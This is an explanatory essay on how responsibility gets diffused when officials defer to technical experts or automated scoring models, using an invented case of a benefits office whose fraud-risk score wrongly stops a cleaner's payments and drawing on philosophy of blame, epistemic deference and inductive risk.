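# Diffusion of responsibility when decisions defer to technical experts or automated systems

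## What responsibility is and the ways it can go missing

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening or blurring of each person's responsibility when several people share a decision. It is best known from emergencies in which many people look on and nobody helps, but it also occurs in offices, committees and laboratories, especially where a decision rests on technical advice. The official who signs can point to the expert or machine behind the recommendation, and the expert can point to the question the official asked. It may be nobody's job to ask whether the arrangement as a whole is a good one. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists, game theorists and lawyers have worked on parts of this problem, but they do not always mean the same thing by "responsibility".

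An invented case helps distinguish the meanings of responsibility. A benefits office uses a statistical model to score each claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that the office is paying too much. If a claim scores above 80, the office stops the payments until someone reviews the claim. One claimant is a cleaner whose employer pays her every four weeks. Once a year two paydays fall in the same calendar month, so the wage records for that month show double her usual income and her score jumps to 86. A caseworker sees the score and confirms the stop. The cleaner had declared everything correctly. She goes seven weeks without the money and falls behind on her rent.

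Three other people contributed to this. An analyst built the model and picked 80 as a provisional cut-off, meant to show staff which claims to look at first. A manager bought the model and turned the cut-off into a rule for stopping payments. A minister, who has never heard of the model, had told the department to save a certain sum on overpayments by the end of the year.

### Five senses of the word

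All four of them are causally responsible for the cleaner's seven weeks, and so are the model and the payroll calendar, since causal responsibility requires no mind and implies no blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral responsibility from both causal responsibility and responsibility as a duty, such as a lawyer's responsibility to his client to behave according to certain standards. Duties that come with a post are role responsibilities. The caseworker fulfilled hers, which was to deal with flagged claims promptly and by the rules.

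Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of blame or praise for an outcome, and "responsibility" without an adjective has this meaning from here on. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Legal liability is a person's or organisation's exposure to payments or penalties that a court can order. Each can easily exist without the others. The minister may have to answer in parliament for a stopped payment she could not have known about, and the department may owe the cleaner her arrears although no individual did anything wrong. The analyst, if he works for an outside firm, might deserve some of the blame but never have to explain himself to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the concept of moral responsibility overlaps with several related concepts, which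 is one reason an inquiry that has identified who is accountable can seem to have established who is to blame.

Responsibility can also concern either the past or the future. After something goes wrong, people can ask who was at fault and who must now act, and the answers may be different people. A new manager who starts the morning after the cleaner's payments stop is not to blame for the stop, but she has a duty to get the payments restarted and to find out how many other claimants are paid every four weeks.

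### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, each necessary and together sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that the person acted with an adequate degree of freedom. The knowledge, or "epistemic", condition requires that she was suitably aware of what she was doing, what might come of it and why it mattered morally. The encyclopedia's entry on computing lists three conditions because it splits control into some causal influence on the outcome and a free choice to act.

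Everyone connected with the benefits office can reasonably say they lacked either control or knowledge, and the caseworker can say she lacked both. Her instructions are to stop anything above 80, and she cannot see how the model arrived at 86. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes judges in several American states who were in a similar position. They used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding the calculation, because the algorithm was proprietary. The analyst had no say over payments, and can say he did not know anyone would use his sorting tool to stop them. The manager is not a statistician, and the test report he saw gave a good overall accuracy figure but nothing about people with four-weekly wages. The minister controlled a budget line but chose neither the model nor the rule.

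How good these excuses are depends on what a person has to be aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four candidates: the action itself under a suitable description, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. Most of the argument about the office would be about consequences. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas, hold that a person must have believed that an event of exactly the kind that occurred could result. Others require only the belief that someone might come to harm. The usual wording of the requirement is weaker still, since it refers to what a person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not she foresaw it.

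On the strict reading, all four people probably escape blame, since the seven weeks came from a quirk in the wage records that none of them had thought of. On the looser reading, the manager, at least, is harder to excuse. He knew that any scoring model makes mistakes and that people pay their rent out of these benefits, and he put the stop before the review. The minister's responsibility is less clear, and depends on whether she could have foreseen that a savings target would push somebody below her to stop payments first and check later. The caseworker's better defence may be the fourth item on the list. Neil Levy argues that we can blame people only if they believed they had alternatives. If she honestly thought that confirming was her only option, then on his view she is not to blame, though Carolina Sartorio disputes that such a belief always excuses.

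Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person when it is her own fault. In the encyclopedia's example, John, who works at a gym, presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she breaks an arm. John did not know the button would do this, but if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread and ignored the warning sign above the button, his ignorance would be his own fault. Holly Smith calls such a step a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. Gideon Rosen calls the duty John neglected a "procedural epistemic obligation", a duty to take steps to find things out. Similarly, if the manager had been given forty pages of technical notes in which the analyst called the cut-off provisional, and had left them unopened, his ignorance on that point would not excuse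 him much.

Zimmerman and others take this line of thought further. If the manager did not know he was doing wrong when he set the notes aside, then that omission was ignorant too, and blaming him for it requires some still earlier fault. The chain stops only at a moment when someone knowingly did wrong, and often there may have been no such moment. Defenders of the argument conclude that people are to blame far less often than we usually think. Critics answer with cases like the babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She was not thinking of the allergy, yet she still seems blameworthy. They add that if only conscious awareness counted, people could avoid blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing.

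That last objection is especially strong in an office, where people can arrange not to think about something. It would be odd if a manager who never wondered about a model's errors were less to blame than one who worried about them and bought the model anyway. The philosophical dispute remains open, but for people whose jobs include a duty to check, the standard of what they could reasonably have foreseen seems much more plausible.

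### Diffusion, displacement, blame shifting and true gaps

When everyone involved has a plausible denial, people tend to say that responsibility has disappeared. That description fits several quite different situations.

Diffusion of responsibility requires several people. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes one common way it happens, which is dividing work into parts that seem harmless on their own but are harmful together. Building a scoring model is one such part, and setting a savings target is another. Group decisions can also diffuse responsibility, because each member can attribute the result to the others.

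Displacement can happen with only two people, when one acts and treats the act as the responsibility of the authority who ordered or advised it. The caseworker displaces responsibility if she tells herself that she merely applied the manager's rule. She can be punctual, accurate and loyal and still give no thought to the cleaner. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, points out that a system of authority could hardly function if people disowned all responsibility, because they would work only when supervised. It relies on people who feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the effects of what they do.

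The distinction between diffusion and displacement may be less clear in people's thinking than it is in theory. For the 1996 study, Bandura's group gave 799 schoolchildren near Rome, aged 10 to 15, a questionnaire of 32 statements, four for each of eight ways of excusing harmful conduct, including displacement and diffusion. Factor analysis, a method for finding answers that rise and fall together, produced a single factor that accounted for 16.2% of the variation, with no separate cluster for either mechanism. Results from schoolchildren are weak evidence about civil servants, but they are a reason not to expect people to use one excuse alone. The caseworker may well think both that the manager decided and that plenty of others were involved.

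People shift blame on purpose, to influence how others judge them. The minister shifts blame if she asks for briefings that leave out how the savings come about, so that she can later say truthfully that nobody told her. Bandura describes authorities who keep themselves uninformed in this way by not asking the obvious questions. If the practice becomes public, they call it an isolated incident and portray their subordinates as misguided or overzealous. He quotes a secretary of state's instruction to a presidential adviser during the Iran affair: "Just tell me what I need to know". Diffusion and displacement can both be sincere states of mind, whereas a person who shifts blame may feel entirely responsible and may do it for that reason.

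A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems called for although no one meets the conditions for it. Suppose the manager in the office example reads the notes, the analyst tests every pay pattern that anyone could reasonably have thought of, the minister asks how the department will find the savings, and the caseworker has the time and authority to check. If the cleaner still loses seven weeks' money through a fault that none of them could have foreseen, no one is to blame. In the problem of many hands, by contrast, responsible people may well exist but are hard to pick out among all the contributors. Philosophers disagree about whether machines that learn create true gaps. In practice, people who were to blame can benefit from the claim that nobody was, so it needs checking against what each person could have done and could have known.

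### Feeling less responsible and being less responsible

The phrase "diffusion of responsibility" was in use before the research on bystanders that made it famous. Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1963), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, used it to explain why groups take more risk than individuals. In an earlier study they had found that groups discussing hypothetical life choices settled on riskier options than their members chose, on average, when alone. In the 1963 study, students in groups of three chose how hard an examination question to attempt for cash prizes. The prizes ran from 17 cents at the easiest level to $1.50 at the hardest, with the odds set so that the expected winnings were 15 cents at every level. Discussion and consensus led to riskier choices, a result the researchers called strongly confirmed for male students. They attributed it to each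 member knowing that he was deciding jointly with others. Runyan later tested this explanation again on a gambling task and described the earlier research on it as equivocal.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) applied the phrase "diffusion of responsibility" to witnesses who fail to help. It distinguished two things that may be spread across a crowd, the responsibility for helping and the potential blame for not having helped. A witness can know she ought to help and also expect that, among so many people, nobody will single her out for blame.

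People in the benefits office act one after another, with unequal powers, and most of them never meet. They do not closely resemble the students, who sat round a table and agreed, or a group of equals watching the same event.

These findings and conjectures are about what people feel and do. They leave open whether anyone in a group really is less responsible. Suppose the office brings in a second caseworker, and either signature is enough to stop a payment. Both sign. The first caseworker knows what she knew before and could have refused just as she could before, so nothing that made her a fit target of blame has changed. Two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, so her colleague's blame does not reduce hers. She may still feel half as responsible, as though the two of them were splitting a fixed amount of blame.

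If the stop needs both signatures, one could argue that each signer is somewhat less responsible for the result, because each signature was only part of the cause. But either signer could have prevented the stop by refusing. Any reduction in responsibility would come from how much each signature contributed, and would be the same if a software fault had supplied the other half of the cause.

The fact that others took part in a decision does not by itself settle how much each person is to blame. But it can also affect the two conditions for blame by changing what each person controlled or could reasonably believe. Suppose a second caseworker's job is to compare the score with the wage slips, and she normally does it well. The first caseworker then has good reason to believe that someone has checked, so her ignorance of an error is more excusable. She has no such reason if she knows that her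 colleague clicks through two hundred cases in a morning.

### The duty to question the arrangement

The duties described so far mostly take the office's way of working as given. The caseworker must apply the rule correctly, the analyst must report accuracy honestly, and the manager must buy sensibly. All three could do these things well while the office went on stopping payments before anyone had looked at the claim. There is a further duty to ask whether the arrangement itself is right, including whether a score should be enough to stop a payment, whether 80 is the right threshold, and whether the savings justify the wrongful stops.

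This duty goes beyond Rosen's obligation to inform oneself, which concerns what a person needs to know to act properly herself. John should have found out what the button did. Nobody would say he also had to ask why the gym put a treadmill switch where a light switch might be, although somebody at the gym should have. The duty is forward-looking, but neglecting it can later be grounds for blame, as with the manager's unread notes.

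Responsibility for checking how a benefits office uses a statistical model is unusually easy to lose. If everyone in the office shares it, each person can leave it to the others, and if it is assigned to no one, nobody notices that it is missing. Staff also can't all bear it equally, because a caseworker with forty claims to clear before lunch cannot audit the model. It is reasonable to think the duty grows with a person's power to change the arrangement and her access to evidence about how it is working, which puts most of it on the manager and the minister. The caseworker still has some responsibility because she talks to the claimants. If three of the people whose payments she stopped this week are paid every four weeks, she may be the only person in the building able to notice the pattern, and she owes it to them to at least tell someone who can change the rule.

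## Why deferring to experts is reasonable and what it leaves unchecked

A caseworker who notices a pattern in the stopped payments may still have a decent reason to keep quiet. The analyst understands statistics and she does not, so when her impression conflicts with his model, she is probably the one who is wrong. Most philosophers would agree that she should give his view a lot of weight, but they disagree about what she should then do with her own doubts.

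Someone who defers to an expert is epistemically dependent, meaning that she has good reason to believe something only because someone else holds the evidence for it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes an expert, A, who has good reasons to believe a proposition, and a layperson, B, who has none of A's evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that B's belief is then rational too. B's reasons are about A, for instance that A has done the long and systematic inquiry that the question needs. They do not strengthen the case for the proposition itself, so a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has examined the evidence.

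Someone who believes a claim on an expert's word may be unable to carry out the expert's inquiry, judge its merits or even understand it. Hardwig thinks the belief is still rational, because a complex society holds far more relevant knowledge than any one person could acquire. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". The person can check the expert by asking other experts, as a patient might ask several doctors about a cardiologist, but this only adds more experts to trust.

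Hardwig accepts that a layperson may well raise a devastating objection, but he argues that only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is any good. The layperson therefore has to let them judge it, and may have to accept that it is a bad objection even though it still seems good to her. She can reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for his colleagues. This arrangement is weak in an office where only the analyst knows statistics, because the analyst then rules on complaints about their own model.

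Sometimes no one person holds all the evidence for a result, as in Hardwig's example of a particle physics article with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, five groups in different places analysed it, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article came about. Hardwig says that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. If only the group knows it, no individual could answer every question about the result, which is awkward if we want to hold someone responsible for it.

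In *Authority*, Willard (1990) described a dilemma for public decision-makers. They have to depend on experts, and doing so is presumptively rational, but their deference tends to close off debate. He did not think telling everyone to master the technical fields was a satisfactory solution.

### How a layperson can judge experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought that Hardwig made trust in experts sound too blind. A novice may have no opinion of her own on a technical question and still have reasons to trust one expert over another. Suppose the analyst tells the manager the model is safe to use, and a statistician at a welfare charity tells him it will misread irregular wages. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the manager could use: the experts' arguments, their credentials and reputation among other experts, their interests and biases, their track records, and how many other experts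 agree with each.

Most of the premises in the experts' arguments come from their field, so the manager cannot tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. He can still watch the debate, and if the statistician answers every point the analyst makes while the analyst cannot answer hers, that is weak evidence that she knows more. It is weak because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

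Experts grant credentials to people who have mastered their field's methods and basic claims. If the field itself is unsound, those credentials are little evidence of expertise. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman quotes a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the analyst's firm sells the model, the manager should trust his assurances less. But the charity has a cause to promote, and Goldman notes that both experts in a dispute often have compromising interests. A bias that runs through a whole discipline is harder to detect, because the other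 experts the manager might consult probably share it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that novices can check some answers they could not have given themselves, because questions can get easier with time. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone outside there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell when it works again. However, novices can seldom get hold of an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right.

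The benefits office could compile a track record for its model, but it would cover only the claims the model stopped. If staff review those claims and count the results, the manager will learn how many stops were mistakes, but nothing about overpayments among claims that scored below 80, because nobody looks at those. If nobody counts the results, the office could use the model for ten years and still have no track record for it.

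*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more pessimistically than Goldman, that laypeople probably can't settle such disputes reliably. That may be right for hard technical disagreements, but the manager has an easier task. He only needs to know whether to trust the model enough to stop people's payments before anyone reviews the claim.

### When agreement among experts means little

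Agreement looks like the simplest evidence to use, and Goldman shows with some probability theory why it can be worthless. How far an expert's assurance should move the manager depends on a ratio: how likely the expert was to give it if the model is safe, divided by how likely he was to give it if it is not. For two experts, X and Y, who both call the model safe, the ratio is a product:

[P(X says safe | safe) ÷ P(X says safe | unsafe)] × [P(Y agrees with X | safe) ÷ P(Y agrees with X | unsafe)]

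Suppose a manager is undecided about a model, and experts X and Y each give the right answer 80% of the time. X's assurance raises the manager's confidence in the model to 80%, and a second, independent assurance from Y raises it to about 94%. If Y simply repeats whatever X says, the manager should stay at 80%. Y's agreement also adds nothing if he goes along with X only 40% of the time but is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. For his agreement to count, Y must have had some chance of catching X's mistake, either by running his own test or by checking X's reasons for flaws.

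Even among careful people, agreement can be worthless as evidence. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch proposed one explanation in 1992, which they called an informational cascade. It requires people to decide in turn, each seeing earlier people's choices but not their evidence.

In a hypothetical case, local councils decide one after another whether to buy the scoring model. Good and bad models are equally common, and each council runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The first council's trial is favourable, so it buys. The second council's trial is also favourable, so it buys too. The third council can work out from these purchases that both trials went well. Even if its own trial went badly, the evidence is two to one in favour, so it buys. The fourth council learns nothing from the third's purchase, because the third would have bought whatever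 its trial showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, as is every later council, so thirty councils could end up using the model on the strength of two trials.

If councils with evenly balanced evidence go by their own trials, the cascade will settle on the wrong choice about 16% of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.58), however many councils join it. If just 21 councils had shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than 3% of the time. Later councils had the information to correct the mistake, but they had no reason to report a bad trial once they had decided to buy anyway.

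### Whether an expert's judgment should replace one's own

Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) defends a demanding kind of deference, known as preemption. Baril's review, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, quotes the book's central claim that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons". On this view, the caseworker should believe what the analyst believes, without weighing it against her own impressions, if she conscientiously judges that she will do better that way than by working things out herself. She keeps her old reasons but does not base her belief on them. Zagzebski compares her to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may also be in a hurry and worried about a fine, but neither is why she stops.

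The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, who originally made it about political authority. If a person forms her own judgment and then gives extra weight to the expert's opinion, she makes mistakes as often as he does when she ends up agreeing with him, and as often as before when she still disagrees. Raz infers that she would do best to follow him every time. Zagzebski adds experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about three-quarters of the trials and are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

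Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that a person who defers like this cannot tell when the authority has gone wrong. Suppose a churchgoer treats her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. This sounds outrageous only because of everything else she knows about women and men, which she is supposed to have set aside. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can destroy one's belief that the speaker is an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey responds that noticing a claim is outrageous means weighing it against other evidence.

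She also thinks Raz's argument proves less than it appears to. A layperson could follow the expert every time because his word always outweighs her own reasons, without setting any of them aside. The layperson would do even better to follow him except when she knew he was wrong or his claim was highly doubtful. This last exception helps only if she can judge fairly well what is doubtful, and in a technical field she may not be able to. Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* (2021) defends preemption on this point, arguing that a layperson may not reject an expert's judgment just because it strikes her as outrageous. Hexsel defends a narrower version that permits disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases.

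Lackey proposes treating experts as advisors instead, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and then have to reach a verdict on all the evidence. She warns that people who have relied wholly on an authority will be badly placed if they ever stop trusting him, because they will have had no reason to collect their own evidence. An office could easily be in this position if, after some years of using a scoring model, nobody there remembers how to assess a claim without it.

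It also seems odd to treat the caseworker as simply the analyst's inferior. She is worse at statistics, but unlike him, she talks to claimants. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) criticises Grundmann's framing of the issue because it fits so easily with the idea of a natural ranking of people by intelligence.

### Following the expert and reporting the doubt

What the caseworker should do can differ from what she should say. Suppose she and the analyst each judge the same 1,000 claims, deciding whether the office is paying too much on each one. The analyst is right 95% of the time and the caseworker 70%. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong about a claim when he is wrong about it.

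| | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 665 | 285 |
| Analyst wrong | 35 | 15 |

The caseworker and the analyst disagree about 320 claims (32%), and the analyst is right about 285 of those (89%). If the caseworker must choose between the two opinions and knows nothing more, she should follow his. To do better than always deferring, she would have to identify claims on which her own judgment was more than 95% reliable, perhaps because she had seen the payslips.

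But the 320 disagreements also include 35 of the analyst's 50 mistakes. If the caseworker reports every disagreement and lets the analyst's answer stand in the meantime, a reviewer who looks only at those claims can find 70% of his mistakes. A perfect reviewer would raise the office's accuracy from 95% to 98.5%. If the caseworker keeps her doubts to herself, or has learned not to form an opinion, all 50 mistakes go through.

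A person can therefore defer in how they act and still have a duty to report their doubts. Hardwig could accept this, since he lets laypeople raise objections. Zagzebski probably could too, because on her view the caseworker still has her own reasons and could write them down without acting on them.

If the caseworker reported every disagreement, about eight in nine of her reports would be false alarms, and she would usually be told she was wrong. An office that could not review 320 claims might ask her to report only the disagreements she felt sure about, which would work if she tended to be right when she felt sure.

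The example also relies on assumptions that may fail. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices. If that were true of the analyst, the caseworker would have much less reason to defer to him. And if she looks at the score before the claim, her errors will probably not be independent of his, because people who work with automated systems often stop checking the evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. In the extreme case where she is wrong whenever he is, her reports would never reveal his mistakes. She would do better to write down her own view before she sees the score.

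### Whether deferring is an excuse

If the caseworker was right to defer, it can seem that nobody is to blame for the cleaner's seven weeks without money. The caseworker can plead ignorance, and the analyst can say he sincerely answered the question the office asked him.

One problem with this argument is that people often defer to an expert on questions he has not answered. Hardwig's layperson has good reason to believe that the expert has done the necessary inquiry. The manager had good reason to believe that the analyst had measured the model's overall accuracy, but no reason to think that anyone had examined whether it was safe to stop payments based on a score alone. That is partly a question of values, which a statistician has no special authority to settle.

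Another reply, from the literature on culpable ignorance, is that deferring can itself be what Holly Smith calls a benighting act, if it leaves a person ignorant of something she should have found out. Gideon Rosen's duty to inform oneself could easily require the manager to ask some of Goldman's questions, such as who is paying the expert, whether anyone independent has tested the model, and how its earlier stops turned out, though it cannot require him to redo the statistics. If he asks none of these questions, his ignorance of the answers is a poor excuse.

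Michael Zimmerman argues that blame for ignorance must trace back to a moment when someone knowingly did wrong. His argument is harder to answer when people defer to one another. Suppose the manager wondered whether he ought to read the technical notes, and a senior colleague he had every reason to trust told him that nobody bothered. Then he was also deferring reasonably when he left them unread, and we have to look for the knowing wrong in the colleague, who may have been told the same thing years earlier. A long enough chain of trust could excuse nearly everyone in it, though perhaps not those whose job includes a duty to check, since they know they have that duty even if they don't know what they would find.

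The analyst's sincerity is not a complete defence either, since a person can sincerely believe something because he was careless. An expert also knows that the people relying on him cannot check his work, so he has a strong reason to tell them what he has not tested. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague told her so, without having seen the test results. Lackey accepts that the diagnosis is correct and that Matilda knows it, but thinks she should not have asserted it as an expert when she could not answer questions about it. The analyst would be in Matilda's position if he vouched for a part of the model that another firm had built.

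The two excuses also depend on each other. The caseworker may have assumed that the analyst had tested the model on unusual pay patterns, and the analyst may have assumed that somebody would review each claim before payment stopped. Either could have checked by asking the other. How far these assumptions excuse them depends on their reasons for making them and on how easy it was to ask. A caseworker who confirmed the stop and reported her doubt has probably done all that her job allowed. If she had the same doubt and said nothing, her reasons to defer were just as good, but she could have reported the doubt.

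### AI systems as authorities

The caseworker defers to a score, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an authority in the same sense as a person. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people do not usually treat calculators or maps as patients treat doctors, but that many now treat AI chatbots this way. It connects this to chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that some systems display with their answers, which makes them seem more like a person who understands the subject. As with a fluent expert witness, a layperson can tell that the reasoning is well presented but not whether it is sound.

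Some scholars argue that people ought to rely on an AI system if its predictions are accurate enough. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects this, arguing that accuracy does not give a system genuine expertise. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. But accountability seems irrelevant to whether a belief is rational, because a thermometer has none and people are right to believe its readings. It matters more to how people may act on the belief. When a caseworker trusts an analyst, the analyst may at least have to explain himself later.

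Some of Goldman's evidence is easier to get for machines than for human experts, but some is less useful. An office can test a model on thousands of old claims with known answers, which it could hardly ask a human expert to work through. But agreement between two AI systems may be very weak evidence that they are right if they were trained on much of the same data, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

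*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that people who use AI enhancements, such as brain implants, to do part of their research remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, although they may sometimes share that responsibility with the group that designed the enhancement. That seems right for a researcher who chooses her tools and puts her name to the results. The argument applies fairly well to the manager who bought the scoring model, but much less well to the caseworker who has to use it.

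## Who answers for the aims and value judgments behind technical advice

The usual way to handle questions of value in a technical decision is to have officials choose the ends and experts find the means. For example, a minister decides that her department should recover overpayments, and an analyst works out how to find them.

There are good reasons for the division. Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, rather than a handful of experts. He adds that people could not run their own lives freely if the findings they relied on had someone else's moral assumptions built in.

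The weakness is that experts answer the questions other people give them. In the benefits office, the minister asked for a certain amount of savings. The manager turned this into a question about which claims were most likely to be overpaid, and the analyst answered it. Nobody asked how many people the department was willing to leave without an income for each million it saved. If a journalist later asks about the cleaner, the minister can truthfully cite the model's accuracy, and the analyst can truthfully say that he answered the question the manager asked.

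In the early twentieth century, Max Weber made the classic case for separating technical advice from value judgments. He argued that people can use science to work out which means will reach a goal and what else those means will bring about, but not to decide whether the goal justifies the means and their side effects. He wanted that choice to stay with someone who would take responsibility for it, though he also feared that trained officials would come to dominate the politicians they served.

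Jürgen Habermas, in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", thought this was already happening to whole societies. In his view, governments had come to justify themselves by keeping the economy growing and avoiding crises. Because these look like technical tasks, the public had little left to discuss except who would manage them best. Habermas called this an ideology because it presents questions about how people want to live as technical problems. His claim is too broad to test easily, but it fits the benefits office, where "reducing overpayments" sounds uncontroversial.

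Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often adopted numerical rules under pressure from outsiders who did not trust their judgment, rather than because the rules had worked in science. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed strict rules for cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and private interests were attacking its projects. French state engineers had a more secure position and kept more discretion. In Porter's view, numbers let officials make decisions without appearing to decide anything. A caseworker who stops a payment because a score is above 80 can point to the rule instead of having to defend a hunch, even though somebody chose that threshold. The rule also protects claimants from her prejudices.

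### How sure an office should be before it stops a payment

Choosing a cut-off involves a value judgment, even if the person choosing it thinks of it as statistics. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, any scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk."

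For the benefits office, a formula can express the argument. Let p be the probability that a payment is improper. Let Cw be the harm of wrongly stopping a payment, and Cm the harm of wrongly continuing one. If the office stops the payment, it is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × Cw. If it continues, the expected harm is p × Cm. Stopping does less harm on average when p × Cm is greater than (1 − p) × Cw, which is the same as:

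p > Cw ÷ (Cw + Cm)

| Harm of a wrongful stop, compared with a wrongful payment | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 |
| Four times as bad | 0.8 |
| Nine times as bad | 0.9 |

If the model's scores are true probabilities, a cut-off of 80 suits someone who thinks a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a wrongful payment. An office that thought wrongful stops were nine times as bad would have set the cut-off at 90 and, with the same model and wage records, kept paying the cleaner, who scored 86.

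Nobody in the office made this comparison. The analyst meant the cut-off of 80 for sorting claims, where a mistake would waste a few minutes of a caseworker's time, whereas a mistaken stop could cost a claimant weeks of income. The manager could say that he took the cut-off from an expert, but the choice was his because he changed what the number was for, though he may not have noticed he was making one.

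He also could not know what ratio he had adopted unless someone checked the scores against real cases. If only 60% of claims scoring about 80 were overpaid, the office was treating a wrongful stop as just 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

The formula leaves out differences between claimants. A wrongful stop does more harm to someone with no savings, so no single cut-off is right for everyone. The formula also assumes that the office must either stop the payment or continue it for good. The office could instead have kept paying the cleaner while somebody reviewed her claim, which would probably have been better than either.

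### Whether experts can leave the value judgments to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably, but not certainly, free of active virus. The same probability might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which use people have in mind. A single decision to accept or reject it would therefore serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet.

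The benefits office made the mistake Jeffrey describes when it used one cut-off for two purposes. If the analyst had given the manager only probabilities, the manager would have had to choose a cut-off himself and would have known he was choosing.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.86 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.86, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view. He also admitted that real science looks quite different, since textbooks state physical laws without attaching probabilities to them. Rudner's point seems correct but fairly minor by itself, because an error of a percentage point or two in a report will often change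 nothing.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) gives Jeffrey a better answer by arguing that scientists make value judgments long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 evaluation, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they decided by majority vote.

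A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will probably make dioxins look more dangerous than they are, and regulators may impose needless costs on industry. One who counts none will make dioxins look safer, and the public may suffer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not fully solve the problem, because most borderline cases came from rats on the two higher doses, whose livers showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise. More data would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

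Regulators who see only the final cancer rates do not know about these choices and cannot correct for them. Douglas concludes that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error themselves. In her view, scientists' values can help settle how much evidence is enough to report a tumour, but wanting to find one is not evidence that it is there. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she extended the argument to policy advice generally.

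The analyst could easily have faced a choice like the pathologists'. Suppose he built the model from past claims that staff had marked as overpaid, including some where the office itself had misread irregular wages. If he counted those as overpayments, the model would give higher scores to people with irregular wages. The cleaner's score of 86 would then depend partly on that choice, and a manager who received only the score could not detect the choice's effect.

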